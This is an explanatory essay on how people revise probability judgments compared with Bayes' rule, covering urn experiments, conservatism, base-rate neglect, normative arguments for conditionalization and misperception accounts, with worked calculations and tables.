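# Bayesian models of human belief updating: conservatism, mental sampling and resource-rational explanations of bias

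## Bayes' rule as the standard for revising beliefs

Bayes' rule is a result in probability theory that determines how confident a person should be in a hypothesis after seeing new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay containing the core ideas appeared in 1763. Since the 1960s, psychologists and later economists have compared people's probability judgments with the rule, using problems whose correct answers can be calculated. People usually revise their beliefs less than the rule prescribes, though sometimes more, and they often neglect how probable the hypothesis was before the new evidence.

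Researchers still disagree about why people depart from Bayes' rule. Some think that people reason much as the rule requires but make an error at one step, or start from assumptions that the experimenter did not intend. Others think that people use rough shortcuts, consult a few remembered or imagined cases, or have only an imprecise sense of how strong a piece of evidence is. A more recent proposal is that the errors result from using limited mental resources efficiently.

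### Edwards's urn problem

Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered this research at the University of Michigan, posed a problem in 1968 about drawing poker chips from urns. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a survey for economists, still uses it to introduce the subject. Two urns each hold millions of chips. In one, 70% are red and 30% are blue, and in the other, 70% are blue and 30% are red. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. What is the chance that they came from the mostly red urn?

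Most people, Edwards reported, answer somewhere around 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%.

Before the draw, the probability that the urn is mostly red is 50%, since the two urns were equally likely. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Calculating it also requires the probability of the sample under each hypothesis. A mostly red urn yields eight red and four blue about 23.1% of the time, and a mostly blue urn about 0.8% of the time. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability that the urn is mostly red is 23.1 divided by the sum of 23.1 and 0.8, or about 97%.

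The same calculation is shorter in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the urn is mostly red as it is if the urn is mostly blue, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips give a ratio of (7/3)^4, or about 29.6. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 29.6 to 1, which is again a probability of 97%.

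Only the surplus of one colour over the other matters. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report to the US Air Force, gave the general formula. Let *p* be the proportion of the commoner colour in the urn and *q* the proportion of the other. Then

log likelihood ratio = (successes − failures) × log(*p*/*q*)

where a success is a chip of the commoner colour. Four red chips in a row are worth exactly as much as eight red in twelve, or 52 red in a hundred. The last of these is hard to believe, because 52% red looks like very poor evidence for an urn with 70%. Such a sample would indeed be a freak from either urn. But it would be about thirty times more of a freak from the mostly blue one, and nothing else enters the calculation.

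Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so researchers usually plot their results in *log odds*. In natural logarithms, each red chip adds 0.85 and each blue chip subtracts 0.85, whatever the current belief, so the whole sample adds 3.39 to a prior of zero. These equal steps look unequal in percentages, where the first surplus red chip raises the probability from 50% to 70% but the fourth raises it only from 93% to 97%.

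How much a chip shifts the log odds depends on the make-up of the urns. The probability that a single signal points to the true hypothesis, 70% here, is its *diagnosticity*. With urns of 60% and 40%, each chip would shift the log odds by only 0.41, and justifying the same 97% would take a surplus of more than eight chips.

### Putting a number on the error

An answer of 75% is clearly too low, but "22 points too low" is a poor measure of the mistake, since the size of the gap depends on where the correct answer lies. Benjamin uses instead a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, in the first economics experiments on the revision of beliefs. It puts a weight on each part of Bayes' rule:

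posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^*c* × (prior odds)^*d*

In log odds, the person adds *c* times the evidence to *d* times the prior. For a Bayesian, both weights are 1. A *c* below 1 is *underinference*, which means drawing a weaker conclusion from the evidence than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a *c* above 1 is *overinference*. A *d* below 1 is *base-rate neglect*, which means giving the prior odds less weight than Bayes' rule does.

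In Edwards's problem the prior odds are 1 to 1, so their logarithm is zero and *d* has no effect. Any error must then come from *c*, which equals the log odds of the answer divided by 3.39.

| Answer | Odds | Log odds | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 97% (Bayes' rule) | 29.6 to 1 | 3.39 | 1 |

The answer in the first row, 70%, is exactly what a Bayesian would give after seeing a single red chip. A person who gives it after seeing a surplus of four red chips has therefore revised their belief only as far as one chip would justify. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, a reissue of the 1968 chapter) offers a similar rule of thumb, that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as one observation warrants. That corresponds to a *c* between 0.2 and 0.5.

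When the priors are unequal, both weights affect the answer. Suppose the mostly red urn has a 10% chance of being chosen, and the sample is again eight red and four blue. Bayes' rule gives a 77% probability that the urn is the mostly red one. Someone who underweights only the evidence (*c* = 0.4, *d* = 1) would say 30%. Someone who underweights only the prior (*c* = 1, *d* = 0.4) would say 92%. With both weights at 0.4, the answer is 62%.

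As Benjamin points out, a person can give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior, so underinference and base-rate neglect can occur together. This is the usual pattern. Writers often describe underinference as too much reliance on the prior and base-rate neglect as too little, which makes the two findings seem to conflict. They would conflict if only the relative weight of evidence and prior mattered, but the absolute size of each weight matters too. The two errors can also cancel out. In the example just given, a person with *c* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.07, who almost ignores the prior, would arrive at the correct 77%.

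Experimenters therefore use equal priors to isolate *c*, and evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses to isolate *d*. Benjamin treats the weights purely as descriptions of what people do, and expects them to vary from one problem to another. A *c* of 0.3 still needs an explanation, which could be that the person distrusted the urn, lost count, or never attempted the calculation.

### Why Bayes' rule is the norm

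Bayes' theorem follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody disputes it. The norm that philosophers call *conditionalization* does need an argument. Under this norm, when you learn some evidence and nothing more, your new probability for a hypothesis should equal your old probability for it given that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. You set the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The scaling preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities, which seems right, since evidence that is true in all of them gives no reason to favour any.

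Intuition aside, there are two well-known arguments for it, one about money and one about accuracy.

The argument about money concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose somebody is 75% confident of a claim and also 30% confident of its denial. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, so she will spend $105 and get back exactly $100. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who proved that anyone whose degrees of belief break the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. David Lewis extended the proof to changes of belief over time, and Paul Teller published the extension in 1973, crediting Lewis.

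Edwards's problem shows how Lewis's version works. Suppose a person accepts the description of the urns and has beliefs that obey the axioms before the draw, but always answers 75% when the sample is eight red and four blue. A bookmaker who knows this proceeds as follows.

1. Before the draw he sells her a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the urn is mostly red, on the understanding that he refunds the price if the sample turns out to be anything other than eight and four. Her own probabilities make this worth 96.74 dollars to her.
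2. He also sells her a ticket that pays 21.74 dollars if the sample is eight and four. She gives that a 12% chance, so she pays 2.60.
3. If the sample is eight and four, he buys the first ticket back for 75 dollars, which is now her price for it.

If eight and four comes up, she loses 21.74 dollars on the first ticket and recovers exactly that on the second, but she has still spent 2.60 dollars on the second ticket. If it does not, she gets her refund on the first ticket, and the second is worthless. Either way she loses 2.60 dollars, and she could have calculated this before the first chip was drawn.

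The argument applies only to a rule that the bookmaker can predict. A person whose answers to the same sample vary at random, some above 97% and some below, can avoid a sure loss of this kind, but a person whose answers always fall between 70% and 80% cannot. The argument also requires that the different things a person might learn exclude one another, a condition Gallow makes explicit in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Counts of chips meet this condition, because a sample with eight red chips cannot also be one with seven. Much everyday evidence does not meet it. For example, a friend who has seen the sample might mention that most of it was red, or that some of it was blue, and both could be true. Once Gallow relaxes the condition, people who do not conditionalize can avoid a sure loss.

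A deeper worry is that the same form of argument also supports the Reflection Principle, roughly the demand that your present beliefs match the beliefs you expect to hold later. That demand is plainly wrong for someone who knows that a few drinks will leave her sure she can drive. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this type from bad ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* replies that the test makes the standard for coherence too strict. Some readers will also feel that losing money to a bookmaker is only a practical misfortune, which a person can avoid by not betting, and doesn't show that anything is wrong with her beliefs.

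In their accuracy argument for conditionalization, *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) scored each state of belief by how well it fits the truth and asked which rule for revising beliefs a person should expect to score best. Under the conditions they set out, only conditionalization has the highest expected score.

A common scoring rule shows why. Let the penalty be the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the urn is mostly red and 0 if it is not. Someone whose old beliefs put the probability given the evidence at *p*, and who plans to state *r*, expects a penalty of

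*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating *p*. In Edwards's problem *p* is 0.967, and the expected penalty for stating it is 0.032. For an answer of 0.75 it is 0.079, about two and a half times as much. The proof works only for scores that, like this one, give the lowest expected penalty for stating one's own probability, and it shares the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive.

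Both arguments set a standard for revising prior beliefs, but not for the prior beliefs themselves. Someone who starts with an absurd prior and conditionalizes faithfully meets that standard. Bayesian philosophers have long disagreed about how far reason constrains a prior, but this doesn't matter for urn problems, because the experimenter supplies the prior.

The other gap, which matters more for psychology, is that neither argument accounts for the effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what the Bayesian norms require of a person: degrees of belief as exact as real numbers, perfect consistency among them, and certainty of every logical truth. A student in a laboratory who has all the information she needs must still work out a value such as (7/3)^4 in her head, with no training, while an agent who met these norms would already know it. Defenders reply that an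 ideal can be worth approaching even for those who cannot reach it, and that theorists can remove the idealizations one at a time, as scientists do with frictionless planes. Edwards was untroubled by the idealization from the start. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) defined a probability as the opinion of a "somewhat idealized person" and remarked that it is hard to be consistent all the time even about simple addition of probabilities.

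The two arguments are good reasons to think that 97% is the right answer to Edwards's problem. But a person who says 75% may still be reasonable, because the gain in accuracy may not be worth the effort of working out the better answer.

### What an experiment needs

Bayes' rule can serve as a benchmark only if the experimenter knows the prior probabilities and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the participant accepts both. This is rarely possible outside the laboratory. Edwards thought it almost impossible to establish the correct probabilities in a real setting, and nearly as hard to make sure that different people bring the same information to it. This is why experiments use urns, or bags of poker chips that stand in for them.

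One experiment in his 1965 report shows the care this takes. Five undergraduates saw a bag from a set of ten, each holding 100 chips. They knew how many of the ten were mostly red, how many were mostly blue, and the exact proportions inside. Before any draw, the experimenter asked them how probable it was that the bag was of each kind. If a student's figure differed from the stated share of bags, the experimenter explained why the share was the best estimate, so that everyone started from the same prior. Twenty chips were then drawn one at a time, and each was put back before the next draw to keep the proportions constant. The student gave a new probability after every chip.

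The experimenters therefore controlled the prior and the proportions, but it is harder to ensure that participants accept them. A student who hears "70 red and 30 blue" but treats the bag as 59 to 41 will answer 80% to Edwards's problem by applying Bayes' rule correctly, and one who treats it as 55 to 45 will answer about 70%. Edwards himself noticed that raising the likelihood ratio to a power below 1 fitted his data well, and that this was equivalent to saying that people behave as though the bags were closer to half and half than they are. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether participants disbelieved the proportions or miscalculated, and they now dispute whether participants believe what experimenters tell them.

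### Two meanings of conservatism

Edwards called the main finding *conservatism*, but the early papers used the word for two different things, which has caused confusion since. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, counted people as conservative when their change from prior to posterior was smaller than Bayes' theorem prescribes. In the abstract of the 1965 report, people are conservative when they overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. The second kind of judgment is better described as a *regressive estimate*, one that is too close to 50%.

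When the prior is 50%, moving too little from the prior is the same as staying too close to 50%. Most urn experiments have used equal priors, which probably explains why the ambiguity lasted. Unequal priors make it possible to tell the two errors apart. Suppose the mostly red urn starts at 90% and two blue chips come out. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 62%. A person who comes down only to 75% has revised too little, yet her estimate is further from 50% than it should be. Suppose instead that the mostly red urn starts at 10% and one red chip comes out. The correct posterior is 21%. A person who says 35% has moved more than twice as far as she should, yet her estimate is still too close to 50%.

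"Conservatism" is most useful as a name for the finding that people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes, whatever the cause. Benjamin, however, uses the word only for one theory of why people infer too little from evidence.

The two patterns may have different explanations. A reluctance to state numbers near 0% or 100% would produce regressive estimates even in someone who had weighed the evidence perfectly. Edwards and Mary Ann Swain tested for this by changing how people answered. Five students divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds, which have no upper limit. The bags were 70 to 30, but the students responded as though they were 55 to 45 when using washers, 56 to 44 when stating odds, and 57 to 43 when using the pointer. The groups were too small to draw much from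 the order of these results, but most of the shortfall remained when the answers had no upper limit.

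## What people do in urn experiments

Psychologists ran most of the classic urn experiments between 1964 and 1973, and economists took up the method after 1980. People usually infer too little from the samples they see, but by how much depends heavily on the problem, and with some urns they infer too much. An explanation of the bias has to account for this variation as well as the average.

The experiments follow one of two designs. In the one-shot design, participants see a complete sample, or just hear its totals, and answer once. In the sequential design, they see the chips one at a time and give a new probability after each. A Bayesian would reach the same final answer in both designs, because the log odds of the chips add up to the same sum, but how the evidence is grouped affects real participants. In an experiment by Shu and Wu, people who saw ten signals one at a time ended up with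 different beliefs from people who saw the same ten in twos or in fives. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people use each new batch to revise their most recent belief, rather than weighing all the evidence together.

The weights *c* and *d* therefore have slightly different meanings in the two designs. In a one-shot study, *c* measures the response to the whole sample, and *d* is the weight participants put on the prior odds the experimenter stated. In a sequential study, *c* measures the response to the newest signal, and *d* is mostly the weight participants put on their own previous answer.

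### Early results with three kinds of bag

Phillips and Edwards found in 1966 that conservatism did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as the data accumulated, but shrank when each chip was less diagnostic. To show how much it shrank, Edwards gives the average *c* for three kinds of bag in one of their groups, twelve people who answered on a logarithmic odds scale. Multiplying *c* by the correct shift in log odds per chip gives the shift these people actually made.

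| Share of the commoner colour | Correct shift per chip (log odds) | *c* | Actual shift per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Under Bayes' rule, a chip from an 85% bag should carry more than eight times the weight of a chip from a 55% bag, but these participants gave it only about twice the weight. They overinferred with the 55% bag, so one of the founding papers on conservatism also contains a clear case of the opposite error. Edwards had noticed something similar a year earlier in a more complicated task, where estimates overshot Bayes' rule only when the evidence was almost uninformative.

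Twelve people is a small sample, and individuals differ a great deal. When Edwards's group ran a similar task with six students, five of them had an average *c* of 0.73 for the 70% bag. The sixth had a *c* of 2.27, which raised the group average to 0.99, close to the Bayesian value of 1. For the 55% bag, the six students' values ranged from 0.27 to 1.68.

### Benjamin's estimates

Benjamin's meta-analysis pools much more data. For the one-shot design, he used 16 papers. Each had two hypotheses, two kinds of signal and mirror-image urns (for example, one split 70 to 30 and the other 30 to 70), and reported enough to calculate the correct answer. Each data point is the mean or median answer to one problem, so the estimates describe groups rather than individuals. The standard error indicates how far chance may have thrown an estimate off, and the true value usually lies within about two standard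 errors of the estimate.

| Design and problems | Weight | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, equal priors, all 147 problems | *c* | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| One-shot, equal priors, participants paid for accuracy | *c* | 0.38 | 0.028 |
| One-shot, equal priors, a single signal | *c* | 0.70 | 0.057 |
| One-shot, a single signal, participants paid for accuracy | *c* | 0.86 | 0.078 |
| One-shot, equal and unequal priors | *d* | 0.60 | 0.066 |
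| One-shot, equal and unequal priors, paid for accuracy | *d* | 0.43 | 0.086 |
| Sequential, response to each new signal | *c* | 0.53 | 0.012 |
| Sequential, weight on the previous belief | *d* | 0.88 | 0.009 |

Every estimate is below 1. People underweight both the evidence and the prior, even when the evidence is a single chip and the experimenter pays them for accuracy.

Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses would isolate the one-shot *d*, but few experiments use it, so Benjamin estimated *d* indirectly. He used the equal-prior problems to predict the log odds people would report after each sample if the priors were equal. He then subtracted this prediction from the log odds they actually reported and compared the remainder with the log prior odds. The remainder was about 60% of the log prior odds, whereas a Bayesian's would equal them. But of the seven bookbag experiments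 that varied the priors, five found that people used them too little and two found that people used them too much.

The sequential figures average results from seven papers, and their tiny standard errors make them look more precise than they are. In those papers and an eighth, which Benjamin left out of the averages because it gave no standard errors, estimates of *c* range from 0.25 to 1.23 and estimates of *d* from 0.51 to 1.88. So the papers probably don't all measure the same constant, and 0.53 is an average across different situations.

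### Why the overall figure is so low

A problem in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1972 paper *Subjective Probability* helps explain why *c* is 0.20 over all problems but 0.70 for a single signal.

Participants were asked about two very large decks of cards. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards carry one mark and one-third carry another, and in deck B the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws twelve cards, of which eight carry the mark more common in deck A and four carry the other. One group judged how probable it was that the cards came from deck A. The odds in favor of deck A double for each card by which its more common mark outnumbers the other, so a surplus of four makes them 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Other groups answered the same question for a sample of four and two, or of forty and twenty. Benjamin reports the median answers, from which *c* can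 be calculated.

| Sample | Surplus | Bayes' rule | Median answer | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 to 4 | 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 to 20 | 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The answers hardly changed, although the correct odds rose from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1. Kahneman and Tversky had predicted this because they thought people judge a sample by how well it resembles its source, which does not depend on the sample's size. Benjamin suggests that the typical participant may have reported the proportion in the sample, which was two-thirds every time. That would also explain why the median answer was again 70% for all three samples when the decks were five-sixths to one-sixth, even though four cards to two now justified 96%. So *c* was even lower, at 0.26, 0.13 and 0.03.

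If people's answers change little while the correct answer becomes more extreme, *c* has to fall. It falls as sample size and diagnosticity increase, and both patterns hold well beyond this problem. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only sample size, and in all nine, larger samples led to more severe underinference. Almost every study that varied diagnosticity found that underinference was more severe when signals were more diagnostic. Across the one-shot problems, raising the diagnosticity from 60% to 80% lowers *c* by about 0.19.

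This explains the low overall figure. Benjamin's 0.20 is the slope of a line he fitted to the answers to all 147 problems, plotted against the correct log odds. The problems with the most extreme correct answers affect the slope most, and these are the problems with large samples or highly diagnostic signals, where *c* is lowest. The three samples in the table show the same effect on a small scale. Their values of *c* average 0.30, but the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of only 0.075, because the correct log odds for the forty-to-twenty sample are so extreme that this sample almost determines the slope by itself.

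The figure of 0.20 depends on which problems experimenters chose, and a collection with more small samples would have produced a higher one. It therefore does not show that people extract a fifth of the information in a piece of evidence.

The average *c* in Benjamin's data doesn't decline smoothly with sample size. For samples of two to six signals, it rises and falls between 0.52 and 1.06, probably because the data for different sizes came from different studies. The nine papers that varied sample size within one experiment are better evidence of how sample size affects *c*.

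Besides diagnosticity and sample size, the rarity of the evidence affects how much people underinfer. In a 1968 experiment by Beach, participants had to decide which of two decks a lettered card came from. For some participants, one letter had a probability of 3% in one deck and 6% in the other. For others, the probabilities were 16% and 32%. The likelihood ratio was 2 in both cases, but people underinferred more when the letter was rare in both decks.

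### Proportion and sample size

Kahneman and Tversky's participants almost ignored sample size. In most experiments people respond to it, but too weakly. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky measured how weakly, using twelve problems in which the urns were always 60 to 40, the samples ranged from 3 to 33 signals, and the more common signal made up between 53% and 100% of the sample.

Their method starts from the formula for the correct log odds, which is the surplus multiplied by log(*p*/*q*). The surplus is itself the product of two things, the sample size *N* and the surplus as a share of the sample:

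log odds = (surplus/*N*) × *N* × log(*p*/*q*)

Taking logarithms a second time turns this product into a sum:

log(log odds) = log(surplus/*N*) + log *N* + log(log(*p*/*q*))

A regression can then estimate a separate weight for each term. For a Bayesian, all the weights are 1. If people ignored sample size altogether, the weight on log *N* would be 0.

Griffin and Tversky published weights of 0.81 for the sample proportion and 0.31 for sample size, but Benjamin could not reproduce them. When he ran the regression on the median answers printed in their article, he got 1.02 for proportion (standard error 0.094) and 0.17 for sample size (0.064). Correspondence with Griffin did not reveal how the original calculation differed. Both pairs of numbers show that people give far more weight to proportion than to sample size, but the published coefficients are a poor choice for use in a model.

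The same regression on Benjamin's 147 one-shot problems provides better evidence. It gives weights of 0.85 (0.071) for proportion and 0.41 (0.049) for sample size. Because the urns varied in these problems, he could also estimate a weight for diagnosticity, which was 0.39 (0.082).

If a sample doubles in size with its proportions unchanged, the log odds should double too. With a weight of 0.41 they rise by only about a third, so *c* falls by about a third with every doubling. Evans and Dusoir showed that this can even lead people to judge the weaker evidence to be the stronger. They asked students whether 8 heads and 2 tails were stronger or weaker evidence of a coin biased towards heads than 70 heads and 30 tails. The larger sample is stronger evidence because it has 40 more heads than tails, while the smaller has only 6 more. But when the larger sample had the lower proportion of heads,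 as it does here, more than two-thirds of the students chose the sample with the higher proportion.

Sample size has more influence in sequential experiments. When Benjamin applied the regression to final answers after sequential draws, the weight on sample size was 0.77 (0.056), almost as high as the 0.81 on proportion. This may be because people who revise after every chip respond to each one as it comes and don't need to look at the overall proportion. Beach, Wise and Barclay found direct evidence for this in 1970. Their participants' answers were consistent with reporting the sample proportion when they saw the whole sample at once, but not when they saw it chip by chip.

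### Early and late evidence

The order of the draws should not affect the final belief. But several sequential experiments have found that early draws influence it more than middle ones (a *primacy effect*), and several others have found that the latest draws influence it more than middle ones (a *recency effect*).

Base-rate neglect is enough to produce a recency effect. If a person gives each new signal the weight *c* and multiplies her previous log odds by *d* every time, then after *n* signals the first has a weight of *c* × *d*^(*n*−1). With Benjamin's average *d* of 0.88, the first of ten chips has about a third of the influence of the last.

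The same arithmetic limits confidence. If someone with both average weights, 0.53 and 0.88, watches an endless series of draws from a 70% urn, her belief hovers around 82%, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. A Bayesian's belief would climb towards certainty. Edwards observed something similar in the five students who watched twenty draws from each bag, who said between 80% and 90% when the correct probability was above 99.9%. The agreement is only suggestive, particularly as Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism stayed constant as data accumulated, whereas fading would make it worse.

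Primacy must have some other cause, because a *d* below 1 always favours the latest evidence. Edwards reports a clear example from 1966. Sixty-four people used a series of reports to judge which of four kinds of attack an enemy was preparing or, in an abstract version, which of four urns a set of matchsticks came from. For some of them, the first ten reports favoured one hypothesis and the next ten favoured another. The others received the two blocks in reverse order. After twenty reports everyone had the same evidence, but people gave one hypothesis an average probability of 44% if its evidence had come first and 38% if it had come second. For the other hypothesis, the averages were 41% and 34%. Early evidence had more influence on 39 participants, late evidence had more influence on 17, and eight showed neither bias.

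Primacy and recency can coexist, since people can give both early and late evidence more weight than evidence in the middle of the sequence. Benjamin knows of no experiment designed to look for both. The usual method, like the one just described, compares the first half of the evidence with the second half, so it can show only which effect is stronger.

### People who do not move

Many participants do not revise their answer at all when a signal arrives. Benjamin reports that this was true of a third to a half of participants in the studies that examined individuals. In one of those studies, Coutts attributed the low average *c* to these cases, but other studies found too little revision even after excluding them.

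This behaviour also appeared in the earlier experiment with the 64 participants. Each of the first twenty reports warranted a substantial change, yet 73% of people left their estimates alone after at least one of them, and one person did so fifteen times. Their remarks suggest several reasons. Some felt that the evidence was too thin to favour any hypothesis. One saw no need to adjust because a report agreed with the earlier ones. Others always moved the same number of washers, either five or one, whatever the report was. Some had no idea how large a change was appropriate. One participant remarked "Getting mighty high!" after reaching 38% for a hypothesis whose correct probability was 98%.

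The most detailed analysis of such cases comes from outside urn research. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each task. After every trial, participants learned whether the assistant had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. Over the 7,200 trials, 67.3% of the ratings did not change.

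The researchers compared the changes people reported with those a Bayesian would have made. Over all trials the slope was 0.494, so on average people moved about half as far as they should have. When people did change their estimates, the slope was 0.949 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.08), close to the Bayesian value of 1. The overall average could therefore come from people who often leave their estimates unchanged and occasionally move them by about the right amount, rather than from everyone moving half as far as they should each time.

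Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are Bayesian whenever they revise their beliefs, because looking only at reports that changed selects the larger responses. Suppose someone ignores two pieces of news and then, after the third, moves far enough to make up for all three. Her overall movement is correct, but she appears to overreact threefold on the one trial where she moves.

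People may also report the same number when their belief has changed slightly. The Bayesian benchmark in this experiment treats a person's initial belief as if it were based on a set number of earlier observations, often ten. With that value, and the typical gap of about 45 points between a person's belief and the outcome, a single trial should move the belief by only about four points at the start of a task and two at the end. Someone who rounds to the nearest five or ten would often report no change. But rounding cannot fully explain the unchanged reports. People who never changed their report in thirty trials saw feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and finished an average of 30 points away from the assistant's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for the rest. Rounding explains even less in urn problems, where one chip can justify a move from 50% to 70%.

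The study still changes how an average *c* should be read. An average of 0.5 could mean that people consistently give the evidence half its proper weight, or that many people ignore it on any given trial, and these patterns would need different explanations. Most of the older studies reported only means or medians, which cannot distinguish the two.

### The missing weak signals

The older experiments are also limited in the strength of the evidence they used. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, re-examined the papers in Benjamin's survey in which people received one signal from mirror-image urns. None of those papers used a diagnosticity below 60%, so the conclusion that people underinfer even from a single chip rests entirely on fairly strong chips.

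Some experiments hinted that weaker signals might give a different result. One was Phillips and Edwards's experiment with the 55% bag, although their participants saw a series of draws. Others used pairs of urns that were not mirror images. In another experiment from 1992, Griffin and Tversky gave people samples of twelve signals, with between seven and ten of one kind. When the two hypotheses put the probability of that kind at 60% and 25%, the median answers ranged from 60% to 90%, and the correct ones from 95% to 99.9%. When the hypotheses were 60% and 50%, so that each signal carried little information, people overinferred slightly, with median answers from 55% to 85% and correct ones from 54% to 80%. Peterson and Miller had found overinference from a single signal as early as 1965, with urns of 60% and 43%.

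For decades, nobody followed up these results with single signals from symmetric urns. When Augenblick and colleagues did, people inferred too much from signals with diagnosticities below 60%.

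## The view that people follow Bayes' rule with a faulty step or different assumptions

Edwards and his colleagues thought that people in urn experiments were doing the right calculation with one thing wrong. Participants who saw chips one at a time changed their estimates in the right direction. For a given bag, the log odds they reported were a roughly constant fraction of the correct log odds, whatever mixture of red and blue chips they had seen. People who were guessing would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

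Answering an urn problem involves judging how probable the sample is under each hypothesis, combining that judgment with the prior and any earlier evidence, and putting a number on the result. Edwards's group called the possible faults in these three steps *misperception*, *misaggregation* and *response bias*, respectively. Later authors added the possibility that people make no mistake but do not accept everything the experimenter tells them.

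### Misperceiving how samples vary

On the misperception account, people apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong likelihoods. In Edwards's problem, the sample has a probability of 23.1% under one hypothesis and 0.8% under the other. Someone who thought these probabilities were 15% and 5% would be correct to infer 75% from them. Her mistake would be in her *sampling distribution*, the probabilities she assigns to all the samples an urn could yield. It would be too flat, giving too little probability to the likely samples and too much to the unlikely ones.

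To test this, researchers can ask people to estimate sampling distributions and check whether Bayes' rule, applied to those estimates, predicts their inferences. Benjamin describes two experiments of this kind. In 1968, Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards asked 24 undergraduates for posteriors in 57 problems, which covered every possible sample of three, five or eight chips from urns with 60%, 70% or 80% of one colour. The students then estimated the sampling distribution for each of the nine combinations of urn and sample size. Their estimates were nearly correct for three chips, too flat for five, and flatter still for eight.

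When the researchers plotted the median posterior log odds against the log likelihood ratios implied by the students' own distributions, the two were almost equal at most points. The students inferred too little by the objective standard, but about as much as their own beliefs about samples implied. They inferred more than their distributions implied only from the most lopsided samples, such as eight red out of eight. Peterson and colleagues suspected that the distributions were inaccurate for these samples, because some of the true probabilities were below 1% and the procedure made such small numbers awkward to give. Small errors matter at that scale, since writing 2% instead of 0.1% changes the implied likelihood ratio twentyfold.

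The other experiment, Wheeler and Beach's *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968), used bets. Seventeen people estimated the distributions for samples of eight from a 60% urn and an 80% urn, and their estimates were again too flat. They then bet 100 times on which urn a sample came from, learning the right answer after each bet. Their first 20 bets agreed closely with their initial distributions. After more rounds of betting and estimating, their last 20 bets agreed with their final distributions. Du Charme's *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (1969) adds that people's revisions became more accurate as their distributions did, as one would expect if the distributions guided their inferences.

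Both experiments were small, and Edwards raised an objection that a larger experiment would not have answered. The students had estimated the probability of a whole sample, such as six red chips out of eight, which already requires combining the probabilities of eight draws. The close match might therefore mean only that people combine evidence equally badly in the two tasks.

### Doubting the law of large numbers

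According to the law of large numbers, the proportion of red chips in a random sample tends to get closer to the true proportion as the sample grows. If people do not believe this, their sampling distributions should be too flat, and more so for larger samples.

Kahneman and Tversky found evidence of such disbelief in 1972. They asked three groups how often the share of boys among a day's births would fall within various ranges, in a region with 10, 100 or 1,000 births a day. The three groups gave the same distribution, even though days with more than 65% boys are fairly common with 10 births and almost never happen with 1,000. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin later paid participants for accuracy and asked each of them about 10, 1,000 and one million flips of a fair coin. The answers were again identical for all three sizes.

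Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond built a model of this in 2016. A person in their model knows that 70% of the chips are red, but treats each sample as if it came from an urn with its own proportion, picked at random from values that average 70%. This makes no difference for a single chip, since the chance of red is still 70%, but the error is serious in a large sample because drawing more chips does not remove the doubt about the proportion.

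The model leaves the spread of these imagined proportions open. Suppose it is wide, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the shape that statisticians call a beta distribution. The person's odds on the mostly red urn, after *r* red and *b* blue chips from urns of 70% and 30%, then work out as

odds = (*r* + 2.5)(*r* + 1.5) / ((*b* + 2.5)(*b* + 1.5))

| Sample | Bayes' rule | Person who doubts the law |
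|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 70% | 70% |
| 4 red, 0 blue | 97% | 91% |
| 8 red, 4 blue | 97% | 74% |
| 52 red, 48 blue | 97% | 54% |

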